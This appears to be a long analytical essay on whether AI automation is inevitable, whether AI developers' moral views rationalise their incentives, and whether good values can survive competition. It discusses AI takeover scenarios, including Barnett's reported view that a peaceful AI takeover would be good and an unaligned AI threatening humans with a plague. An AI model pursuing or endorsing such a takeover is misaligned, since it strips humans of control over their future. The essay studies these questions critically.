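In *Technocalvinism*, Drago disputes that the path is fixed, comparing the Mechanize view to Calvin's doctrine that God has settled in advance who will be saved. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI models aligned to individual users, so he too has a product to promote. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. Some historians blame the lack of draft animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed carts, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs. He adds that the ancient Greeks built an analogue computer in the second century BC, and that nobody made anything so complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD.

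*No True Scotland* collects other surprising divergences among premodern societies. It presents them as evidence that technology has more viable paths than we would naively assume, but acknowledges doubts about how far they apply to modern societies.

The wheel is a more mixed example than Drago suggests. Mesoamericans invented it independently, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. But a selection account of technology also needs people to adopt the efficient solutions they discover, and the example counts against that account because Mesoamericans did not widely adopt the wheel.

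A determinist can reply that the Aztecs only needed more time. Drago objects that this makes the thesis unfalsifiable, since no absence of a technology could count against it. He adds that it confuses independent invention with diffusion, because a society may get a technology only when outsiders bring it. He says the claim that nobody can refuse a technology with a decisive advantage is unfalsifiable too. If we judge whether a technology had a decisive advantage by whether people built it, no historical case could contradict the claim. Barnett and colleagues come close to this reasoning when they set aside human cloning because its benefits would take decades to arrive.

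The thesis could be made testable, though. Barnett and colleagues name two features to check, whether a technology has close substitutes and how soon its advantage arrives. A researcher could score many technologies on both before looking at which ones societies adopted. Neither side has done that. Both chose their examples knowing how each case turned out, and the examples can mislead. A commenter on Kulveit's post mentions silk, whose production China kept from spreading west for several centuries despite enormous incentives to acquire it. That could be read as successful control or as only a long delay.

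The answer depends on the length of time considered. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent disputes about whether AI will transform society are really disagreements about the history and future of technological change. They identify two camps, which disagree about questions such as what time frame a prediction should cover. The Chinese monopoly looks temporary two thousand years later, but it lasted for many generations.

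### Do departures from the path correct themselves?

Ilija Lichkovski raises a different objection. He argues that some people and moments have far more influence than others, so a few events redirect everything after them. His main example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of five incoming American missiles to be a false alarm and did not report an attack. If he had reported one, nuclear war might have followed. Lichkovski thinks many such events together make technological histories diverge.

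Petrov's decision is no evidence against Barnett and colleagues' claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, since nuclear weapons already existed. But it damages their other claim, that the course of civilisation is fixed, because a world after a nuclear war would have differed in almost every way that people care about.

The better test of whether the order of technologies matters is whether early differences grow or disappear. Lichkovski points out that the Chinese had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but that it had less effect there because their script needed thousands of characters. *Human agency at stake*, a reply by the pseudonymous writer senyakk, draws the opposite lesson, since movable type did eventually spread and digital typography now handles Chinese characters easily. Similarly, Cornelis Drebbel built a navigable submarine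 in 1620, but almost two centuries passed before anyone used one in combat. In senyakk's view, accident determines how long societies diverge, but human needs bring them back towards whatever serves a purpose best.

Human needs alone seem too weak to determine which technologies a society adopts. People in Mexico needed to move goods for centuries but did not adopt carts. Something has to penalise a society for keeping a worse method, and the obvious candidate is competition from a rival that uses a better one.

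### Competition between societies

The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a theory of this kind in 2015, called military-economic adaptationism. As Kulveit and colleagues summarise it, economic and military competition constrain outcomes on a large scale, even if everyone is free to make uncompetitive choices locally and for a time. A society may keep a practice it values even if this makes it poorer or easier to attack. If a rival adopts a more competitive practice, the society can copy the rival, fall behind or be conquered. In each case the more competitive practice becomes more common. Over several centuries, nearly every society on a continent might end up with similar armies and industries, even though people in each village or company argued and made choices.

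This makes determinism a matter of degree. Competition constrains societies more tightly when rivalry is intense, and more tightly over long periods, because small disadvantages have time to accumulate. Dafoe's account can also explain one of Drago's counterexamples. Drago says that many peoples in Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states because they lacked the kind of competition that produces them, which is what Dafoe's theory would predict.

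There is also systematic evidence for the weaker claim, that competition affects the pace of technological change. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, studied the adoption of twenty technologies over almost 200 years. They argue that competition between states speeds adoption because leaders fear attack or coercion by countries that have the technology first. Their findings do not show that the eventual outcome is fixed.

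Competition does not fully explain military technology either, although one would expect it to matter most there. Gunpowder originated in China, and people across Eurasia used it expertly, but by the 1700s Europeans dominated gunpowder technology. *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* argues that competition alone cannot explain why Europeans developed it further than anyone else. It proposes a tournament model in which rulers compete for a prize and their armies improve by fighting. Political incentives and military conditions determine which rulers keep investing. If that is right, the effects of rivalry depend on what rulers stand to win, which institutions can change.

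The defensible claim about AI is therefore that a company or state will find it hard to forgo a large advantage for long while it competes intensely with a few rivals. If the main rivals reach an agreement they can enforce, that condition no longer holds, and the theory gives no reason to expect the same outcome.

It also leaves open which kind of AI is the most competitive. Drago thinks that AI that assists people could rival AI that replaces them, because it has more potential customers, and developers who serve more customers can improve faster and cut costs. He wants talented engineers and investors to support it before it is profitable, as governments once did with renewable energy. His evidence that agents were still unreliable dates from 2025, and they have improved a great deal since, so AI that assists people now faces stronger competition. But his strategy relies on deliberate choice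 only early on, to change which product later wins, so nobody has to resist competition indefinitely.

### Why timing and manner still matter

Even if full automation is certain to arrive, people may still have reason to care when and how it does. One commenter on Kulveit's post compared this to stopping a car, which a driver can do by braking or by hitting a wall. Barnett and colleagues themselves allow for some choice, since they say developers can hasten automation and governments can delay it.

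Suppose a year of delay costs b in lost benefits, such as cures that arrive later. Suppose it also lowers the probability of a permanently bad outcome by r, and that this outcome would involve a loss L, measured in the same units as b. The delay is worthwhile if

r × L > b

This comparison does not depend on whether AI is inevitable. Barnett argues that b is very large, because faster progress could save billions of lives, and that r is close to zero, because a pause would not meaningfully reduce the risk of a violent takeover. These would be reasons to go faster even if humanity could refuse AI altogether. The moral disagreement also affects the comparison, because Barnett's calculation concerns violent takeover, while Kulveit and colleagues would also include a peaceful and permanent loss of control in L. On their view, a delay could be worthwhile even if violence were very unlikely.

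Kulveit thinks that during a delay humanity might become better at coordinating and so more able to choose among technologies. Other commenters note that developers would know more about how to build advanced AI safely. Some measures also work only if they come early. Drago argues, for example, that the market for AI that assists people is strongest while ordinary people still have wages to spend. If nobody uses the extra time to prepare, however, the delay would achieve little and r would be small, as Barnett believes it is.

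*Water Above the Ocean* argues, from a position close to Mechanize's, that the way automation arrives matters. Its author, a self-described technodeterminist, thinks that how a society produces things largely predicts what it will be like, and for that reason shares the worry about governments that no longer need their citizens' labour. The author compares automation with the end of British rule. Independence was coming for India, Canada and Australia alike, but Canada and Australia gained it slowly and peacefully, while in India millions lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died. The author also accepts that slowing down does harm, and expects that delaying self-driving cars would lead to many deaths.

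Senyakk agrees with Barnett and colleagues that automation is inevitable, but thinks that who owns the machines, and therefore who benefits, remains a political choice. This seems right for the near term. Over longer periods, Dafoe's argument also applies to ownership, and a country will find it hard to keep a generous arrangement that makes it much less competitive than its rivals.

Drago goes too far when he says that people who believed their cause inevitable would not need to work for it. Someone can consistently think that an outcome is bound to happen and want it sooner. But the claim that "someone else will build it anyway" reduces Mechanize's credit as much as its blame. If rivals would do the same work at about the same time, Mechanize does little harm by doing it, but it doesn't bring the cures any closer either. If its work brings them closer, it also leaves society less time to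 prepare, and the founders would be responsible for both effects.

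## The view that moral frameworks only justify what incentives favour

In his reply to the Mechanize essay, Kulveit called it an example of what clever people come up with when they do evil things and want to see themselves as heroes. He added that people who have staked their careers, money and status on making human labour worthless will try hard not to notice that they have a choice. This applies the rationalisation thesis to the essay's three authors. The claim is hard to test because moral views can come to match incentives in several ways. People may talk themselves into convenient views, powerful people may promote those views, or the people who take the jobs may have held them all along.

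### How people persuade themselves

In motivated reasoning, a person's wishes steer the search for reasons. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, argued that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions and that people reason afterwards, more like a lawyer building a case than a judge looking for the truth. In his main example, an adult brother and sister sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, and suffer no harm. Most people who hear the story immediately say this was wrong. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception, and many keep their verdict even after they run out of reasons.

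This example shows reasoning following intuition, but the rationalisation thesis holds only if incentives also shape the intuition. Some of the studies Haidt reviews partly support that claim. When people expected to discuss an issue with a partner whose views they knew, they shifted their own stated views towards the partner's before the two had met. Students with strong opinions about the death penalty accepted research that supported their opinions and looked much harder for flaws in research that didn't. An engineer who joins an AI company gains colleagues to agree with and a decision to defend, so both effects would push the engineer towards the company's view.

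Haidt presented his model as a plausible hypothesis, since much of the evidence came from outside moral judgement. In his model, people rarely argue themselves out of an intuition, but they can sometimes change other people's minds by prompting a new intuition in them. So even if Haidt is right, moral argument could affect what AI developers build, as long as they hear it from other people.

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, asks why people would have evolved to rationalise. He defines rationalisation as inventing, after an action, the beliefs and desires that would have made it rational, and often then adopting them. In one study he cites, experimenters tricked people into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Thailand and Greece. People who thought they had chosen Greece came to like it more.

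Cushman answers that instincts, habits and social norms contain useful information that people have never put into words. In Fiji, a taboo stops pregnant women from eating certain seafood. Most of the forbidden species are toxic and especially risky for a fetus, but the women follow the taboo without knowing exactly why. If a woman notices that she avoids a fish and concludes that it must be dangerous, she has invented her reason. Cushman calls this a useful fiction, because her belief is true and she can apply it elsewhere, for instance by not giving the fish to sick people.

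Rationalisation is useful only if whatever shaped the behaviour also tracks what the person needs to know. Taboos that protect infants may last because they protect them, whereas a company's habits last because the company does well. An engineer who infers that releasing products quickly must be good, because the company does it, may learn something true about what is profitable but nothing about what is right. Other replies to Cushman raise related doubts. Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka (2020), in *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy*, question whether rationalisation makes beliefs more accurate. *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020) objects that it is unlikely to be adaptive in many important areas, and *Rationalization and self-sabotage* (2020) warns that it adds errors to the model of the world that people use to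 plan. It seems likely to work badly for advanced AI, because nobody's habits have had long to adapt to the technology.

### Ideas that serve a dominant interest

Convenient ideas can also spread without anyone deceiving themselves. In *The German Ideology*, a manuscript he wrote with Friedrich Engels in the 1840s, Marx argued that the class that controls material production also controls "mental production", so its ideas prevail. He argued that a class that wants to rule has to present its own interest as everyone's. He noted in the margin that this claim is true at first, because a rising class shares many interests with the other classes it needs. In his account, some members of a ruling class make their living by perfecting its illusions about itself. They may quarrel with the members who run things, but he thought the quarrel would end once the class was in danger.

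Tafani (2022), in *What's wrong with "AI ethics" narratives*, similarly treats the AI industry's talk of ethics as mystification, and connects it with the industry's influence over culture and regulation. AI companies fund research and employ many of the experts on their own products. They also train the chatbots that many people now ask about AI, and so control mental production in a fairly literal sense.

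If this explanation is right, the popularity of a moral view will depend on whose interests it serves, regardless of how its author arrived at it. A philosopher might conclude for purely academic reasons that faster progress in AI is a moral duty. Companies could then fund, invite and quote that philosopher and ignore a colleague who disagrees. The view could therefore function as ideology even if the philosopher were sincere and argued well. Marx's remark about quarrels can also be tested. Safety researchers and product managers at an AI company may disagree when business is good, but on his view they should unite when the company's survival is at stake. Resignations and public dissent at such a moment would be evidence against his view.

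### People who already held the view

A company's staff can also share a convenient moral view because people who reject it don't apply. Suppose 1,000 people have the skills to build the most advanced AI, and only 100 of them think building it is right, while the rest think it is wrong. Half of those who approve take jobs in the industry, along with 2 per cent of those who disapprove, who perhaps need the money. The industry then employs 50 people who approve and 18 who don't, so about 74 per cent of its staff think their work is right, compared with 10 per cent of everyone qualified to do it, even though nobody has lied or changed their mind.

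The moral views have an effect here, although an outsider could easily mistake this for rationalisation. If only 10 of the 1,000 people approved, the same rates would give the industry about 25 staff instead of 68. The industry could offer higher salaries, but that may be expensive. Drago says Meta offered one AI researcher a billion dollars, the researcher refused, and the company reportedly had to add another 500 million. When skills are this scarce, the moral views of qualified people could slow a company down even if nobody inside it changes their mind, though those views mostly affect who does the work if there are many willing replacements.

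The three mechanisms therefore lead us to expect different things:

| Mechanism | When the person forms the view | If the incentive disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated reasoning | Usually after the incentive appears | The person's view weakens or changes |
| Ideology | At any time | The person keeps the view, but fewer people hear it |
| Selection of believers | Before taking the job | The person keeps the view, but different people join the industry |

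### The exchange between Kulveit and Barnett

One commenter told Kulveit that the Mechanize founders had held similar views well before they started the company. If so, they could not have adopted those views to justify their work there.

Kulveit answered by quoting a comment Barnett had written about two years earlier. In it, Barnett described how AI and robots might go from producing 10 per cent of GDP to producing nearly all of it within one to ten years. People would then retire and hand over power, the values of AI systems would drift, and humanity would end up disempowered or extinct. Barnett called this scenario somewhat likely and "very bad", and was unsure what to do about it. But he also thought people might avoid it, because they could use AI to foresee the danger and find ways to reduce it. Kulveit argued that Barnett's forecast was much the same in 2025, but that he now considered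 the result inevitable and good, and had forgotten his own reasons for thinking people could prevent it.

Barnett replied that his views had changed, but by less than Kulveit thought. He quoted another of his comments from 2023, which said that a peaceful AI takeover would be good. He said the comment Kulveit had found was badly worded because it left out his distinction between peaceful and violent disempowerment.

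The second comment supports Barnett on the main moral question, but his explanation doesn't fit the older scenario perfectly, because people in that scenario give up power willingly and the harm comes later, when AI systems stop listening to them. It also doesn't explain why the essay left out the reasons for thinking the outcome could be avoided.

Barnett's view of peaceful takeover has been consistent, which counts against the idea that working at Mechanize produced it. Selection of believers predicts this consistency, since people who don't mind AI taking over are more likely to found a company that automates everything. Motivated reasoning predicts his change of view on inevitability, but we would see the same change if he had thought about the question further, become convinced and started the company for that reason. To tell these apart, we would need to know whether he changed his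 mind before or after deciding to found Mechanize, and what new evidence he had seen by then. Nobody in the exchange established either. The exchange is also no evidence either way about ideology, because the essay could owe its readership to the interests it serves no matter when its authors formed their views.

Other commenters looked for motives in the essay itself. One pointed out that most of it argues that automation is inevitable and only the end argues that it is good, which is how people might write if they were trying to ease a bad conscience. As another commenter said, this is weak evidence, because authors have many reasons to give one point more space than another. A different commenter noted that the essay leaves out Barnett's view, expressed elsewhere, that an AI takeover would probably be good because AI systems would get what they want. If the authors left it out because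 readers would dislike it, they were choosing arguments to suit their audience, which may be misleading but is not self-deception.

### Careful builders, accelerationists and ethics washing

A common moral argument for building dangerous AI is that careful people must do it before careless people do. All three mechanisms would help this argument spread. It allows a worried engineer to take a well-paid job, it suits investors, and people who accept it are more likely to join the industry. Nearly any company can also make this argument. Suppose five companies each believe they are more careful than the other four. At most one can be right, so we know, without examining anyone's motives, that at least four are wrong.

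A weaker form of the argument may only require a company to be more careful than whoever would replace it if it withdrew. Several companies could use this form correctly at once, but each would need evidence about its likely replacement as well as about its own good intentions.

Accelerationists want AI to develop as fast as possible. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev analyse a well-known example of this view, the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in 2023. They find that the manifesto equates market success with moral legitimacy, on the assumption that growth and innovation eventually benefit everyone. It treats optimism as a moral duty and often dismisses critics as Luddites or communists. These principles seldom conflict with an investor's interests, so his conduct will seldom show whether he is following his principles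 or his interests. The two would conflict over a regulation that shielded companies he had invested in from competitors. A consistent accelerationist would oppose the regulation even though it would make him richer.

Critics often accuse AI companies of ethics washing. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, defines this as appearing to take an ethical worry about AI seriously and then dismissing it with a meaningless seal of approval. Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, argues that most published AI principles work like this. Words such as "fairness" are vague enough for a company to define them to fit a product it has already decided to make, and the company faces no penalty for breaking its own principles. In 2019, for instance, Google announced an outside council to review its AI projects but gave it no power to veto them. Munn also cites writers who think companies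 promote ethics to delay legislation.

Munn has better evidence on whether principles change conduct than on why companies publish them. In one study he describes, researchers told software developers and students to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. This made no discernible difference compared with a control group. In another, researchers interviewed people at five companies developing AI. Everyone interviewed said that ethics was important but that their development work took no account of it.

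These studies support the part of the strong rationalisation thesis that says moral frameworks don't affect what people build. But they count against the part that says people use those frameworks to justify their work, because developers who needed a justification would have said their work was ethical. Munn thinks ethical questions never come up in much AI development. The studies also concern codes that nobody enforced, and a company might treat the same code differently if a regulator or a large customer could punish it for a breach.

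Ethics washing also differs from rationalisation because a company that does it knows the ethics is for show. Robin Berjon uses "ethicswishing" for the sincere but mistaken belief that people are well equipped to act ethically if they are committed to doing so and understand technology. Penalties for false claims could deter ethics washing, but they would do little for sincere people who have overlooked something. If Haidt is right that people seldom question their own intuitions, those people need outsiders to challenge them.

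Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warns against the opposite mistake of equating moral philosophy with ethics boards and self-regulation and then dismissing all of it. She sees ethics as a form of inquiry that can question any practice, including self-regulation by companies. Green (2021) similarly thinks the dispute in technology ethics is about what "ethics" involves and who gets to define it, not about whether to be ethical. Bietti's point matters for the rationalisation thesis because accusing a company of ethics washing is itself a moral argument, which requires some idea of what real ethics would be.

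### Does a suspicious origin make a belief false?

Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. A salesman who says a car is reliable may be right, but his motive still matters because he would probably say the same about an unreliable car.

A speaker's incentives affect how much their statement should change your estimate. Suppose you think there is a 40 per cent chance that a rival would soon build a certain AI system if one company decided not to. An impartial expert, who would say the rival would build it 80 per cent of the time if that were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false, tells you that it would. Your estimate should rise to about 73 per cent. If you heard the same claim only from an executive whose funding depends on it, and who would make it 95 per cent of the time if it were true and 90 per cent of the time if it were false, your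 estimate should rise only to about 41 per cent. The executive's incentive makes the statement very weak evidence, but it doesn't make the claim less likely than you already thought. If the executive denied the claim, against the company's interest, your estimate should fall to 25 per cent.

Philosophers have studied a more ambitious use of origins, the debunking argument, which is meant to show that a belief is unjustified, not that it is false. In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova gives the usual evolutionary form, that you believe what you do just because you evolved to, so you are not justified in believing it. This works only if the cause of the belief has no connection with its truth, so that you would hold the belief whether or not it were true, and if you have no independent support for it.

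Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, directs such an argument at moral realism, the view that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone thinks or feels about them. Evolution has strongly influenced what people value, and Street asks realists how that influence relates to the moral truth. If there is no relation, our values could match the truth only by luck. If there is a relation, it might be that ancestors who could perceive moral truths left more descendants. Street thinks this is poor science because there is a simpler explanation. Parents who care for their children have more surviving children, whether or not caring for them is independently good. She thinks theories on which value depends on our own attitudes avoid the problem, so she does not conclude that all moral judgements are mistaken.

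Vavova replies with a dilemma of her own, which she also presents in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*. To show that evolution has probably led us away from the moral truth, we need some idea of what the moral truth is. If the debunker allows us no moral assumptions, we cannot tell whether evolution has misled us, so we have no reason to worry about our moral beliefs. If the debunker allows us some, we may have reason to worry, but we can use those assumptions to find and correct our mistakes.

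Her reply works best against attempts to debunk all of morality at once. A debunking argument aimed only at AI developers can succeed more easily because it claims less, but it also leaves more ways to check the suspect belief. Most people came to believe, without ever being paid by an AI company, that nobody should impose grave risks on strangers. Much of the case for careful builders also rests on factual questions that outsiders can investigate, such as how far behind a rival is or which company tests its models more thoroughly. If developers have a strong motive to accept a convenient argument, we should give their acceptance little weight and check the premises ourselves, because the motive doesn't settle whether the premises are true.

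### Applying the thesis to its advocates

People who say technology is inevitable have interests too. Drago argues that the belief lets people who speed up a harmful technology feel blameless. He adds that Mechanize was recruiting, so it had a reason to convince talented engineers that automation would happen whatever they did. But Drago's own company needs engineers who believe people can steer AI, and his argument would help recruit them.

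Critics of AI can also build careers on their moral views. O'Hara (2026), in *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics*, calls AI ethics a "growing cottage industry". An ethicist who decided that AI raised no special moral problems would have less to publish and less reason to ask for funding. The field also selects for believers, since someone who had always thought AI harmless would be unlikely to enter it.

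Oldenburg and Papyshev also find forms of determinism among opponents of accelerationism. People who warn of human extinction often treat artificial general intelligence as unavoidable and want experts to govern it, which would give experts like them more influence. Some scholars who study present harms such as surveillance and bias suggest that those harms are too deeply embedded for regulation to help. Oldenburg and Papyshev analysed only one text from each camp, which is modest evidence about the movements but shows that determinism can accompany very different interests.

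Moral criticism can also serve interests that are not financial. Harcourt coined "us-washing" for criticism of AI that flatters the critic by blaming machines for human faults. He remembers a notice on a station cash register that told staff to smile when they gave change. He says people who had already turned smiles into a tool of customer service should not be surprised that they have also invented chatbots that offer condolences. He includes consumers in this criticism, because blaming only greedy companies would also be us-washing.

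If self-interest were enough to discredit a view, it would discredit the views of developers and critics alike. It would also count against the rationalisation thesis when someone who sells automation puts it forward, since that person gains if the public dismisses moral objections as posturing. We can reasonably trust people less when they have more at stake, and a founder's shares may be worth far more than a lecturer's salary, but we still have to assess everyone's arguments.

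### Conduct that incentives do not predict

According to the strong rationalisation thesis, once we know people's incentives, learning their moral views should not help us predict what they do. We could test this by comparing people who have similar incentives but different moral views. Suppose a company asks a group of engineers with similar pay, shares and job prospects to work on an AI weapon. If the thesis is right, those who had already said that such weapons were wrong should be no more likely to refuse than the rest. If they refuse more often, and lose money by it, their moral views probably had some influence.

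The argument for careful builders would suit such a test because it sometimes recommends actions that are bad for business. A company that sincerely accepted it would share its safety methods with rivals and support enforceable rules that also bound itself. It would stop building if its careless rivals stopped, and withdraw if it found that its likely replacement was just as careful. A company that used the argument only as an excuse would have no reason to do any of this unless it was profitable.

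It is hard to establish that the conduct was costly. A company that delays a product for safety reasons may gain a better reputation, attract idealistic staff or avoid stricter regulation, so the delay could be a good investment. Historians have a similar problem working out how much profit Britain gave up by abolishing the slave trade. The best evidence would come from people who could foresee a large loss and had little to gain, such as an employee who resigns quietly and forfeits shares. They would also need to have stated their principle in advance, since people can invent principles afterwards to fit what they have done, as Cushman describes.

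A few clear cases would refute the claim that moral views never affect what people do, but not the weak rationalisation thesis that incentives bias people towards convenient views. Someone may give up a fortune for one principle and still rationalise nearly everything else.

If researchers found nobody inside AI companies acting against their incentives, that result would be harder to interpret. People who object to the work on principle may have already left or never applied. Researchers would have to find the people who turned down the jobs, most of whom will not appear in any company's records. Studies of current staff alone are therefore likely to underestimate how often moral views change what people do.

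## The view that good values can hold their own under competition

People can sincerely hold a moral view and make sacrifices for it, yet make no lasting difference if people who don't make those sacrifices outcompete them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme version of this worry in his 2004 paper "The Future of Human Evolution". He thought evolution might keep producing complex, intelligent things while eliminating every kind of being we care about. In one scenario, minds run on computers and replace their own mental functions with specialised modules that work better, until a hugely productive economy contains nobody who is conscious. In another, minds that only work leave more copies than minds that also joke, play and make art. Bostrom argued that under some conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed which kinds of beings prosper.

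The blogger Scott Alexander gave the argument its best-known form in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). He imagines rats arriving on an island with enough food to leave them time for art. They breed until the island can feed no more of them. One sect then gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die. Eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that revives it dies out within a few generations. Alexander sees the same pattern in arms races, sweatshops and tax competition. When one competitor gains an advantage by sacrificing something else, the rest have to make the same sacrifice or lose. Afterwards their relative positions are about the same, but they have all lost what they sacrificed.

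*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that niceness could win if they were only 95 per cent selfish. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi Mowshowitz uses one of Alexander's examples to show how gloomy this way of thinking can get. Coffee growers discover a pesticide that raises yields but makes customers sick without their knowing why, and Alexander assumes the growers will use it. Real growers might fear discovery, or might not want to poison anyone.

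These replies describe most present-day competition better than the rat story does. Many governments are corrupt, for instance, but few seize most of their country's wealth. But a little unselfishness survives only where there is slack. On a full island, a sect that was 95 per cent selfish would gradually lose to one that was entirely selfish.

### Competing now and spending later

Another reply is that good values are not a handicap even if competition is fierce, because an agent with good values can compete as hard as any other and use the resources it gains to pursue those values later. Carl Shulman made this case in 2012 by imagining two civilisations that spread through empty space. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Both send out probes that build more probes wherever they land.

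Such a probe would have to carry a vast store of software, star maps and technical knowledge. Shulman estimated that an instruction to start creating happy lives once the expansion was over might add one part in a billion to this store. Since the probe would also need engines, fuel and machinery, the instruction might slow it by only a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, much less than the difference luck would make. A trillionth would eventually be decisive if the race went on forever, but the race has to end because the expansion of the universe puts all but a limited number of galaxies out of reach.

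Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a more general version of the argument in 2019. His "strategy-stealing assumption" is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide later how to use. If humans controlled 99 per cent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controlled 1 per cent, the humans could divide into 99 groups, each as large as the AI and competing as effectively. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans would keep 99 per cent. Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, but he considers it a good enough approximation to start from, and he lists eleven ways it could fail.

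If this is right, good agents can keep their values but have to postpone acting on them. Postponing doesn't help Alexander's rats, because competition on a full island never ends. It works only if competition eventually stops or eases and the agents still have the same values when it does.

### Can values survive the wait?

Shulman thought values would be fairly easy to preserve. Genes mutate, but computers can compare several copies of a file and correct the errors. Robin Hanson, an economist who had written about races to colonise space, agreed that patient competitors could keep much of what they won, but said this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person that patient.

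Error correction protects the values of an agent that copies itself exactly. But an AI system in a long competition would need to redesign itself, and might have to choose between a more capable successor and one whose values it could verify. Suppose one agent insists that its successors share its values, while another wants its successors to be powerful whatever they value. The second agent can skip the checks and adopt promising designs sooner. Caring about preserving one's values is then a handicap, and the strategy of competing now and spending later is harder to copy than it looks.

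There is also pressure in the other direction, since an agent that doesn't care what its successors are like will have few descendants that resemble it. Competition might therefore favour moderately stable values that still drift. This would be bad for any plan that relies on an AI system serving human values through a long period of rapid change. It would be equally bad for an AI with a fixed, fanatical goal, which would make it less likely that a single arbitrary goal takes over the universe. Drift would not make present choices pointless, since traits can survive long periods of fierce competition. Animals still carry traits that their ancestors had hundreds of millions of years ago.

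An AI company that joins a race so that it can later use its position well relies on a version of Shulman's argument and faces the same problem. Its staff can't use error correction to keep their motives from changing, and after ten years of competing, the company may have replaced most of the people who intended to use its position well.

Christiano thinks the most important of his other possible failures is that people may learn to build powerful AI without learning how to make it pursue goals they choose. Several others concern what people need in the meantime. Humans are fragile, so an AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release a plague, and people could not make an equivalent threat against it. People also want to enjoy life now. If they put only a tenth of what they had into long-run influence while the AI in his example put in everything, the AI's share of the total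 would rise from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent.

Christiano's assumption requires only that both sides have an equally good strategy available, so neither has to wait to see what the other does. One commenter on his essay misread this, imagining a gunfighter who plans to copy his opponent's strategy of shooting first and dies before he can draw. But the commenter also raised a better objection, that a small hostile group might attack in secret before the majority knew it had an opponent. If the majority finds out in time, it can stop the minority directly, which Christiano thinks is often better than copying its strategy.

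### Costs that come from the values themselves

In a talk called "Can goodness compete?" (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated several problems that people tend to confuse. One is whether human workers can compete with advanced AI. He thinks they clearly can't in the long run, but that human values still could. When someone hires a guard to protect their children, the guard's work serves the parent's values. AI systems could similarly work towards goals that people choose.

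It may also be harder to make AI pursue good values than to make it pursue something easy to measure, such as clicks. Developers who insist on good values would then be at a competitive disadvantage, known as a safety tax, but better alignment techniques could reduce it.

Carlsmith also sets aside races like the prisoner's dilemma, which coordination can in principle solve. He thinks "Meditations on Moloch" doesn't adequately distinguish such races from a harder problem, in which good values put their holders at a disadvantage even if nobody is wasting anything and AI does exactly what its owners want.

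Carlsmith gives several ways good values could put agents at a competitive disadvantage. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal, although this refusal can also serve as a commitment device and win them partners. The most competitive strategy might involve a great deal of suffering or tyranny, which good agents would want to avoid and their rivals would not mind. Good agents may also have vulnerable people to protect, or may stop to think while others press ahead. Carlsmith is wary of taking comfort from the success of liberal democracies, because about a century of evidence covers few of the possible political systems.

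His main example is agents with "locust-like" values, who want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose that burning an entire galaxy would let an agent reach the next one 1 per cent faster. An agent that wanted to turn galaxies into paperclips would hate to do this, so it and a good agent could agree not to. The locusts would refuse, because they want to burn the galaxy. Shulman's Eudaimonians could match the locusts' speed by burning galaxies too, but they would then have less left to turn into happy lives.

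When a member of the audience questioned how general this was, Carlsmith conceded that it was slightly unfair of him to choose which rival the good values had to face. It would be remarkable if the assumption held against every possible value system, and the dangerous ones may never exist. He also doubts that competitiveness is a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land. But he sees a gradual pressure towards locust-like values, because an agent may gain an advantage if it starts to want power for its own sake.

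### When spending costs territory

How much an agent loses by acting on its values early depends on whether there is anything left to race for. Suppose two value systems start with equal resources. One consumes 1 per cent of its resources each period, perhaps on leisure or on helping the weak, and reinvests the rest. The other consumes nothing. As long as there is unclaimed territory, both grow at the same rate on whatever they reinvest. If the territory runs out after t periods, the consuming system's share of it is

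share = 0.99ᵗ / (1 + 0.99ᵗ)

This comes to 47 per cent if the race lasts 10 periods, 27 per cent if it lasts 100 and less than 1 per cent if it lasts 500. If the system had postponed all its consumption until after the race, it would have had half in every case. The size of the handicap matters as much as the length of the race. With a handicap of 1 per cent, the rival becomes twice as large as the system after 69 periods, but with a handicap of a trillionth, this would take about 700 billion periods.

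Now suppose that the two systems have divided all the territory equally and neither can take the other's. If the consuming system still uses up 1 per cent of its remaining stock each period, it will have 37 per cent left after 100 periods. It will have used the other 63 per cent for things it wanted, and its rival will no longer gain any territory as a result.

However, the borders stay secure only if the consuming system can defend them. If a successful attack takes ten times the defender's resources, the system can safely consume nine tenths of its stock and keep the last tenth for defence. If an attacker could win with only slightly more resources than the defender, the system could not safely consume anything while its rival hoarded.

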